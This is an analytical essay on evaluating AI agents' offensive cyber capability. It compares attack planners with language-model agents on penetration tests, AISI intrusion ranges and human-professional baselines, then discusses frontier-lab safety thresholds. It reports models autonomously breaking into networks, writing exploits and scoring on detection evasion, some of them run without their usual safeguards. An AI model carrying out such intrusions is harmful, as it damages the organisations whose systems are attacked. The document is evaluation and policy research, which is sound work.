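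Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the earlier systems at almost every milestone. It performed well up to the seventh, while the others rarely got past the fourth (having an exploit to try). However, the March 2026 edition, which reprints the same experiments, labels most of the other systems as running on o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, so the gap is partly due to the difference in models.

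Wang and colleagues then replaced one half of the winning pair, Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, at a time. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different scaffold, OpenInterpreter, and ran Claude Code with o4-mini. Neither combination reached the third milestone on any target. Taken alone, each swap would suggest that the replaced part deserves nearly all the credit. But when both parts are necessary, removing either one eliminates the result, so the swaps don't show how to divide the credit between them.

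They also don't show that Claude Code is the better scaffold for every model. With o4-mini, PentestAgent, one of the earlier systems, reached the fourth milestone, further than Claude Code did.

In CheckMate, Wang and colleagues' own combined system, the planner works out which actions are possible, and a language model chooses among them and carries them out. The planner is therefore only partly responsible for choosing the next step.

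CheckMate obtained a session with an ordinary user's rights in 88% of its attempts. The paper reports that CheckMate improved on Claude Code by more than 20%, which would mean that Claude Code succeeded in at most about 73% of its attempts.

On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average. These figures are 53% and 54% lower than Claude Code's, which must have been about $1.45 and 17 minutes. When Wang and colleagues ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks. CheckMate's costs also varied less, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.13, compared with 0.45 for Claude Code.

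The savings come from tasks that Claude Code could already do. The planner's side made the agent cheaper and more reliable on those tasks, but only the results on all 120 targets can show whether the agent could break into more of them.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from planning. CheckMate has a library of ready-made actions for specialised security tools, so the language model has fewer commands to compose. Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of helping Claude Code on 20 tasks. One let it search a database describing more than 14,000 tool components, and the other had it keep a structured plan in a file. CheckMate was cheaper, faster and more consistent than both, although every method obtained a session at least once. This is decent evidence that reference material or a written plan can't replace the planner and ready-made actions together. But Wang and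 colleagues never gave Claude Code the ready-made actions without the planner, so the actions and the planner could have contributed in almost any proportion.

The example that Wang and colleagues describe most fully suggests that search played a small part. CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26, many of them because it switched from one line of attack to another or gave up on a tool after a simple permission error. A planner has very little to search in a three-step attack, so CheckMate's advantage there probably came from sticking to one approach and having working commands available.

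Longer attacks should give a planner more to do, but these single-application targets may offer no route to another machine. CheckMate's 88% therefore provides almost no evidence about movement through a network, the task attack planners were built for.

### A plan written by people

Experts can also write the plan by hand. If a model gets a correct plan and still fails, the failure must come mostly from carrying out the steps or checking their results. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), done for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, used this approach on a Windows network with several machines.

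They tested five models from late 2025 in three modes. In the expert mode, the model received a fixed list of tasks and a way to check each one. In the self-planned mode, it wrote its own list. In the autonomous mode, it received only the objective and basic facts about its starting position, and had to explore the network before planning. The second of their two scenarios required more movement between machines than the first. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of the number in the plan. It omits DeepSeek V3.2, which mostly failed to get the attack software running.

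| Model | Scenario 1, expert | Scenario 1, self-planned | Scenario 1, autonomous | Scenario 2, expert | Scenario 2, self-planned | Scenario 2, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |

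Turning these figures into percentages and comparing the modes directly would be a mistake, because a model that writes its own plan can fill it with easy tasks, and each figure is the best of several runs. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks in the first autonomous scenario but never reached the final target. Opus 4.5 failed to obtain the administrator's credentials in its self-planned run but found another way in and read the protected file.

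The expert columns are easier to interpret because every model had the same plan. Three models completed the whole first scenario, but none completed more than six of the ten tasks in the second, even with the plan. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is often execution and verification rather than forming a plan. This seems right for models of that generation, and it means that a planner that only listed steps would have solved the smaller part of the problem.

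Besides ordering the steps, the expert plan told the model what each step should achieve and how to recognise success, so some of the benefit came from knowledge that a planner would need from its library. The autonomous mode had some structure too, since the model first drew up something close to an attack graph, a map of the network with preconditions and results for possible moves.

The same language model carried out the attack and judged whether each task had succeeded. Mamun and colleagues checked its judgments by hand only for the expert runs, so errors could have raised or lowered the scores in the other two modes.

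The expert plan cut Sonnet 4.5's token use from 1.25 million in autonomous mode to 129,000 in the first scenario, but raised it from 205,000 to 515,000 in the second. Knowing the next step does not save tokens if the model spends half an hour failing at it.

Checking preconditions, as a planner does, might have prevented one common error. Several runs continued as though they had working administrator credentials after the judge had found that they had none. But the same strictness could be a handicap. If the library had contained only the usual route to the protected file, a planner would have stopped at the point where Opus 4.5 found another way to reach it.

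### When a language model writes the planner's input

The old practical objection to planners was that someone had to describe every attack step by hand. Language models have started to do this work. *CVE2AP*, from October 2026, tests whether they can turn short public descriptions of vulnerabilities into PDDL. It covers six models, with twelve combinations of instructions and aids, and uses 21 vulnerabilities for which experts had already written attack paths.

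GPT-5.5 did best. On average, 86.9% of its files had correct syntax, and a planner could find a route to the goal in 78.6%. Returning the planner's error messages to the model for up to three more attempts helped most consistently. Across the models, this raised the share of files with correct syntax by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a solution by up to 41.

It is much less certain whether the files described the vulnerabilities correctly. A second language model approved 93.1% of GPT-5.5's files, but only 53.8% passed a text-similarity check. If the percentages cover the same files, the second model must have approved some in which no attack was possible even in theory. A planner can also find a route through a file that gets the real flaw completely wrong. The researchers didn't carry out any of the attacks.

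Using a language model could still save a lot of labour. GPT-5.5 typically took about 85 seconds per vulnerability, so 300 vulnerabilities would take roughly 7 hours, while the estimate that Lippmann and Ingols cite implies 50 to 600 hours. At the reported rate, about 64 of the 300 files would have no solution, and somebody would need to check the meaning of the rest. *CVE2AP* also covers only one vulnerability at a time. In a chain, the effect of one step must match the precondition of the next, and files written separately may not use the same facts.

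*AEGIS*, which a Singapore Armed Forces test centre described in January 2026, connects the modelling to real machines. It produces attack scenarios for training defenders. Language models look for published exploits and test them individually, and a search program then combines the successful ones into a route, carrying out each step as it goes. Nobody has to draw the attack graph in advance, but the system needs full access to the network. On an exercise network of 46 machines, its two scenarios compromised three and four machines, while two scenarios written by people compromised 11 and 28.

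The team had first tried two language-model agents, Cochise and OpenHands, on the same network, both running Sonnet 4.5. Each had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours. Cochise never got in, while OpenHands got in every time but never moved to a second machine.

The search program may not account for all of the difference between these failures and the finished scenarios, because *AEGIS* also had access to every machine, could test exploits in isolation, and used a different language model, Kimi K2. The team attributes a substantial advantage to white-box information. An agent with the same access and the same tested exploits, but no search program, would have been a much better comparison.

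The main experiment measured the scenarios' value as training. Six teams of defenders faced both kinds without knowing which ones *AEGIS* had produced, and 75 participants rated them for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The average ratings differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations, well within the limit of 0.5 the researchers had set for equivalence. This result is useful to exercise designers, who had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths. The experiment didn't measure uplift, because it didn't compare attackers with and without the system.

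This weakens the objection about hand-built models. An expert no longer has to describe each new flaw for the planner, although somebody may still have to correct the description. But a planner that gets its input from a language model can no longer serve as a baseline for what is possible without one. If the planner gets through an unfamiliar network, the language model may have done the hardest part before the search began. Even if the developers freeze the library of actions before they see the target, the language model still deserves credit for writing them.

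### Booz Allen's attack harness

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes the strongest claim about added software. The American consulting firm tested 18 models on a Windows company network, recording how far each got through an intrusion, with and without a stolen login. It also tested whether they could find flaws in compiled software, and averaged the two scores to produce its Cyber Weapon Index. Each model controlled an attacking machine directly, with no menu of tools or other scaffold.

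Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Booz Allen then paired "Claude Sonnet" (presumably Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet in the table) with a scaffold, which it calls an attack harness. It reports that the combination "rivaled" Mythos.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* calls this a gap of 67 points closed by plumbing. That goes beyond the evidence. Booz Allen gives no score for the combination, and the finding seems to concern intrusions alone. Sonnet 5 scored 27 for intrusion and 0 for finding flaws, while Mythos scored 86 and 74. If the harness had raised Sonnet's intrusion score to 86 and changed nothing else, its index would be

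$$\frac{0 + 86}{2} = 43,$$

about half of Mythos's.

Even the narrower finding is hard to use, because Booz Allen doesn't report how many times it ran the combination or what the harness did. The harness may have contained a planner, a library of prepared actions, or only a better way of keeping notes. The result is a reason to test models with added software, but we can't tell whether planning made the difference.

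The firm also has a commercial interest in finding that cheap software makes weaker models dangerous. Its press release for the report introduced Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). The finding may still be true, but this interest makes the missing numbers matter more.

Booz Allen soon reissued the report with an addendum that replaces some of the rankings after tests of newer models. Sanabria (2026) reports in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that the updated charts show GPT-6 Astra reliably completing the intrusion, as Mythos already did. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 had taken full control of the network in every attempt. The index still tests models without a scaffold, and this update has no new result for the harness.

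### A weak model or an understated one

When a planner improves a model's results, we can take the improvement as a sign of the model's weakness. Claude Code kept abandoning its approach on targets that needed only a few steps, and the models in *Autonomous Adversary* acted on credentials they didn't have. If a simple program has to keep track of the approach and the credentials, the combined system's success is weaker evidence of the model's own ability to run an intrusion.

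An improvement from adding a planner can also mean that the test without one understated the danger. Real attackers can add software too, so an ability that appears only with that software still matters to defenders. Booz Allen takes this view and argues that organisations should assess the whole system instead of the model alone.

These readings are compatible, because a model can be bad at planning and that weakness can matter little to someone who has a planner. They differ over how much the model contributes once the planner is there. If it contributes very little, a weaker model or ordinary software could replace it, and restricting access to the strongest models would do little to stop such attacks. If it contributes a great deal, the model's score without a planner leaves out an important capability.

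One way to find out would be to run CheckMate with o4-mini. If it still obtained a session in about 88% of attempts, the planner and its library would deserve most of the credit. If the rate fell sharply, that would suggest that CheckMate relied on abilities that Sonnet 4.5 had and the weaker model lacked. A better test would replace the language model with conventional software while keeping the planner and the actions the same, since this would provide the missing $v(P)$.

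The case that unaided tests understate a model's capability would be much stronger if a general-purpose planner, finished before anyone saw the target networks, helped the model on many different ones. It would be stronger still if the model could build the planner itself, because then an attacker wouldn't need to find one.

To show that the agent's weakness is poor planning, researchers would have to compare two versions with the same actions and the same record of the network, varying only whether a search program helps choose the next step. If planning is the weakness, the search program should help more as routes get longer and have more dead ends. If it helped just as much on three-step attacks, better record-keeping would be a more likely explanation.

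It is still unclear whether the newest models gain from planners. CheckMate's results are for Sonnet 4.5, and the models that Mamun and colleagues tested are about a year old. Some tests also leave little room for a gain. In its network attack simulation, Irregular measured average success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so a planner could add at most six percentage points to the first score and nothing to the second, even if it might help on a harder network.

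Some practitioners still see a benefit from surrounding software. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Grieco of Cisco says the models work best with experienced security testers and a harness. But this observation comes from daily work, where it is hard to separate the effect of the testers' skill from that of the software.

Cost may be easier to measure for now. A planner could save a good deal on GPT-6.2 Astra's long runs through Zero Energy without raising the success rate. Applying CheckMate's 53% saving to those runs would be guesswork, because that figure comes from minutes-long attacks on single applications. A useful experiment would run a current model on a network with many machines, with and without the planner, and include failed runs in the cost.

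## Reading tests that used no planner

The test results that most influence officials in 2026 compare a language model with an older model, a group of professionals or an ordinary security tool. These comparisons can show how fast models are improving, or whether a model could replace a hired expert. They don't show whether a planner could have done the same work, although readers can sometimes make a reasonable guess from the published details.

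### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is an AISI range with 32 attack steps, in which the designers planted a route from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the route in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens.

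AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved after further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. Anyone citing a result for Mythos Preview therefore has to say which checkpoint produced it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In all these attempts, the attacker started with access to the network.

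If the designers wrote the planted route as a planning problem, a planner would return the 32 steps almost immediately. That would only confirm that ordering the steps was not the hard part.

A planner that had to discover the network would be more informative. AISI counts completed steps, so the planner's score could be compared with the models' averages of 16 and 22. If a planner with a stock library of actions reached step 16, Opus 4.6's average would be weak evidence of anything new. The planner might well stop much earlier. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code, among the skills the chain requires. A library of fixed actions is likely to fail there because each program is different. This is an inference from the range's design, not a reported result.

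### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The fictional company's Windows systems form three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research. The attacker's goal is to gain administrative control of the research group, and AISI did not deliberately create a route to it.

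GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI sees the result as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models.

The five hours in that headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its medians were 15.4 hours and $168. Some of the coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

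Several conditions made the models' task easier than a real intrusion. The models worked without their usual safeguards and faced no security team. Zorz adds that AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well on nested virtual machines, and that the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

The most important test condition was a router misconfiguration that let the models reach protected internal services directly, though without login credentials. AISI had meant the attacker to start outside the network and take over the outward-facing machines first. AISI says the models effectively began as an intruder who already had a foothold, so the test is much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

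Lack of internet access held the models back, and AISI thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. It calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for the models' ability on this network, but they might do worse against a defended one. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC does think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, probably in ways that an alert defender could detect.

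In Irregular's September evaluation, GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, although it later solved Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened. This is another reason for caution, because the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", or the foothold may have mattered a great deal.

### How much 12 out of 12 can show

An unbroken run of successes does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will always succeed. Suppose that it has the same chance $p$ of solving Zero Energy in every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of 12 successes in a row is then $p^{12}$. A 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the value of $p$ at which 12 straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

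$$p^{12} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/12} \approx 0.74 .$$

The 12 successes are therefore compatible with a model that fails about one run in four. The table gives intervals for the other results, calculated the same way.

| Range | Model | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
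| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this wide between two equally good checkpoints. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is much harder to explain by luck. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could be at most about 26%, well below the Astra models' lower limits. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its score of zero applies only to this test's conditions.

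These intervals apply only to further runs on the same range from the same starting position. The Zero Energy runs also all shared the router fault, so repeating them cannot average out its effect. AISI has a sample of only one for estimating what share of hardened networks GPT-6.2 Astra could get through. One success in one trial gives a lower limit of 2.5%, which is almost no information.

Reliability also affects how to read the costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 is a fair guide to the price of an intrusion because no run failed. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, as the first Mythos checkpoint did on The Last Ones, needs about 3.3 attempts per success, and an attacker would have to pay for all of them.

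### Could a planner have solved Zero Energy?

Zorz and Thesis9 report a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, another language model. Readers who want to cite Zero Energy as evidence of a new capability may want to check whether AISI's technical report includes a scripted attacker or a human team on the same range, since either would change how to interpret the result. The discussion of planners that follows is inference.

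A planner working from AISI's own description of the network would probably have missed how the models got started, because the intended design did not include the router fault. It might have reported that the internal services were out of reach, which would have been correct for its model but wrong for the real machines. A planner that scanned the network itself would have had a better chance, but only if someone had given it an action for testing that kind of fault.

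SpecterOps' involvement also suggests that the simplest kind of planner would have failed on Zero Energy. The company makes BloodHound, a planner of this kind that searches Windows permissions for a path to an administrator's account. SpecterOps probably wouldn't have helped to build a hardened range and left in a route that its own product finds. Running BloodHound on the finished range would be an easy way to check.

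The best evidence that a planner would have fallen short is that the models built tools, work that according to Zorz drew on cryptography and operating system internals. A planner's fixed library of actions may lack a step that the attack route requires.

But tool-building does not prove that the library would have lacked anything. The models had no internet access, so an agent that needed a well-known program missing from its machine would have had to write a substitute. A planner's developers could have installed the original beforehand. Repairing a broken tool is a useful skill, but the repaired tool may add nothing to what was already available.

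AISI could settle much of this from its records by listing the steps in each successful run and marking those that public tools could already perform when the test began. If public tools covered every step in even one run, a planner with a good stock library might have completed Zero Energy, provided it could recognise what it found. If all 23 successful runs depended on at least one step that no public tool offered, the case for a new capability would be strong. AISI would need to publish only the counts, not the steps.

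### Professionals on a university network

A human baseline can show whether an agent does work that an organisation would otherwise pay a person to do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the most ambitious one. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and real users. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS, the team's own scaffold, ran for 16 hours with each of two sets of models, but only the first ten hours of each run counted.

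Every valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for seriousness, plus points for technical difficulty. The difficulty score depended on how hard the flaw was to detect, $D$, and to exploit, $E$. A participant received $D + E$ for exploiting the flaw, or $D - 0.2E$ for confirming that it was there without exploiting it. For example, if $D = 4$ and $E = 5$, exploiting the flaw is worth 9 points and confirming it is worth 3. The table shows some of the results.

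| Participant | Valid findings | Seriousness | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

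ARTEMIS with several models came second overall. Its placing depends little on the scoring formula, since ARTEMIS would also have come second on seriousness alone and third on difficulty or the number of valid findings. Two of its eleven findings were false, while most of the professionals submitted no false findings.

ARTEMIS beat nine out of ten people, but ten is a small sample. Even if they had been a random sample of professionals, the 95% interval for the share that ARTEMIS would beat would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The researchers recruited them through referrals and calls for volunteers, so the sample was not random. Each version of ARTEMIS also had only one run.

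ARTEMIS and the professionals had equal time, but ARTEMIS worked on up to eight lines of investigation at once. It averaged 2.8, so its ten hours contained about 28 hours of agent work. The best professional also had an advantage, having studied the network from outside before the official start. The agent's parallel work is a real benefit to an organisation deciding whom to hire, but it makes the agent's skill harder for a researcher to compare with a professional's.

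The paper's abstract compares the $18 hourly cost of some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and came seventh, while the version that came second cost about $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

*Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, a post from Gray Swan, an AI security company that took part in the study, describes the network as hardened. That is doubtful, because all ten human professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access. Without this human baseline to show how hard the test was, an agent's critical findings would look more impressive.

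The study tested no planner, though Incalmo came closest to being one. Incalmo had succeeded on 37 of 40 networks in its developers' tests, but on the university network it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task structure. The failure supports the suspicion that Incalmo's earlier success owed a lot to tools prepared for the developers' test networks. It is poor evidence about planners in general, because Incalmo relies on a language model to choose its tasks.

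A baseline from an ordinary tool may have been available without another experiment. The university already scanned its machines every month with Qualys, a commercial vulnerability scanner, and set deadlines for fixing what it found. Comparing the latest scan with ARTEMIS's nine valid findings would have shown how many the scanner had missed. Lin and colleagues say that the other agents mostly reported the kind of flaws a scanner finds, while ARTEMIS also exploited more complex ones. But one of ARTEMIS's critical findings was a set of servers still using their factory passwords, which scanners commonly check for.

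The scaffold made a large difference on this network. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Comparing the agents only on puzzles would therefore not have shown most of what ARTEMIS added.

### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

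AISI also uses people as a baseline less directly, by estimating a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons at this reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and their success rates on the longest tasks were so close to 100% that the tests could hardly measure their time horizons.

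Most of the human times in this measurement are experts' estimates, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

Even with better timings, human hours would not be a good measure of novelty. ADAPT, which has no language model, got through a course network representing about three weeks of full-time study, a longer task in human hours than The Last Ones. A task may take a person a long time because it requires original thought or because it involves a lot of routine checking, which conventional software does very well. If a language model completes a 20-hour task, an employer learns how much labour it might save, but an evaluator still has to find out whether the task required original thought.

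### Earlier models as the baseline

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench and gives 95% confidence intervals for their success rates. Each task gives the model a vulnerability, and the model must develop a complete, working exploit for it.

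Comparing models on the same tasks is a good way to measure how far one developer trails another, which governments need to know for planning. The NCSC, for instance, expects models with downloadable weights to reach capabilities similar to those of the Astra models during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that such models trail the leaders by four to six months. Comparing the models with a planner or a human team would add little to that forecast.

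ExploitBench tests whether a model can write an exploit, not whether it can carry out an intrusion. The model does not have to find the vulnerability, move between machines or decide which target to attack next. In planning terms, writing an exploit adds an action to the planner's library. An attack planner would score zero because planners do not write exploits, so it would be a pointless baseline. A fairer conventional baseline would be a program that generates exploits automatically, like those that competed in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

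Comparing a model with its predecessor can also show which skills have improved. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. No security team was watching in Zero Energy, so the Astra models' advantage over Sol there might shrink on a range where an alarm could end the run.

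An earlier model is a convenient baseline because the evaluator already has the test, and Booz Allen's index similarly ranks models against one another. But such a ranking doesn't show whether the oldest model failed because the task was hard or because it kept writing malformed commands, as many models did a year or two ago.

### Scanners and Metasploit in 2024

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a much-quoted early study by Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois, used ordinary security tools as its baseline. "One-day" vulnerabilities are flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 (87%). Agents using the other language models exploited none, and the web scanner ZAP and the exploit collection Metasploit also failed on all 15.

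The 87% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts. The agent's success rate per attempt was 40%. More importantly, GPT-4 received the public description of each flaw, which ZAP and Metasploit had no way to use. When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 1 of the 15 flaws. With roughly equal information, it therefore exploited just one more flaw than the ordinary tools did.

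Metasploit's zero is also hard to interpret because its score, like a planner's, depends on what people had put in its library. The zero doesn't show how much work it would have taken to add what was missing.

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that exploit code for many of these flaws was already public and easy to find, and that the agent could search the web. On this view, GPT-4 had found and assembled other people's work, and the study did not show that it could analyse a flaw and write an exploit itself. The objection is sound, because the experiment could not distinguish reusing public exploits from writing new ones. The result still has some value, since an agent that finds, adapts and runs public code saves an attacker some effort. But the right baseline for that ability is a person with a search engine, or a simple script that downloads the public code and tries it.

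Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the study's scores are now only of historical interest. The choice of baseline still matters, because attackers continue to use agents with familiar tools. In November, the NCSC found that attacks with AI agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability", but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Counting only successful break-ins would miss these differences, so a comparison with ordinary tools should also record how long each attack took, how much it cost and how many targets the attacker could attempt at once.

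## Which comparison a policy threshold should rest on

The ability to carry out attacks with familiar methods, but faster and at lower cost, counts as dangerous under some thresholds but not others. Some developers compare a model with public tools or with people who lack the model, while others set a limit on what the model can do regardless of what else is available.

### What the thresholds compare with

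The table below quotes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The wording for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which lists the thresholds that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had as of January. The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. METR, which evaluates AI models, included the Code's definition of cyber offence in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code.

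| Developer or rule | Operative words | Compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Attackers' present limits, with no date |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Nothing, except that "novel" implies earlier attacks |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
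| Amazon | "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" | Public tools, for a moderately skilled person |
| Microsoft, "High" | "meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" | The same person without the model |
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Automated takeover, from start to finish, of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Present barriers, with no date |

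OpenAI's High threshold refers to removing existing bottlenecks, so it matters what planners could already do. By 2010, a planner could order more than 60 attack steps, so ordering steps was hardly a bottleneck for anyone who had a planner. The bottleneck was describing the network to it. A model that can work out an unmapped network therefore removes an existing bottleneck, while one that only orders known steps removes little.

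The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold requires automation and could miss a model that greatly strengthens human attackers before it can automate attacks. The worry is fair, but OpenAI's wording, "including by automating", leaves some room for other ways of removing a bottleneck.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't name a baseline year, but its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline. When OpenAI decides which kinds of risk to track, it also asks whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost without frontier AI, using tools like those of 2021.

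Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. It has no cutoff date, so it includes later improvements in conventional software. ADAPT, a 2024 planner that solved a university's course network, therefore belongs in this baseline but not in one restricted to 2021. Both baselines exclude any planner that uses an action library written by a language model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level. Reaching the alert threshold is an early warning that a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. Google has since released Gemini 4.

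The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber offence. The Forum's January list gives a cyber threshold for Anthropic, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reported two months earlier that the company had no formal one at any level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, in February 2026, so this disagreement is mostly of historical interest. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which sorts models into tiers and responds to California's AI transparency law, SB 53. OpenAI also covers cyber offence in a document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

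The EU Code leaves developers to define their own cyber tiers. The August 2025 version of METR's template suggested a tier for models that can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, for roughly the cost of hiring experts or less. This compares the model with a paid professional. A program such as ADAPT might come close to meeting the time condition on a network that suits its library, which is a reason to check what the challenges consist of before relying on the eight-hour figure.

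American guidance leans towards comparison with existing tools. The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, released in January 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to consider how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. It is voluntary and sets no cyber threshold. SB 53, which is binding, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not contribute materially. When a planner and a language model carry out an attack together, how much the model contributed could therefore become a legal question.

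### The "Critical" rating of the Astra models

*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out the novel end-to-end attacks quoted in the table, given only a general goal.

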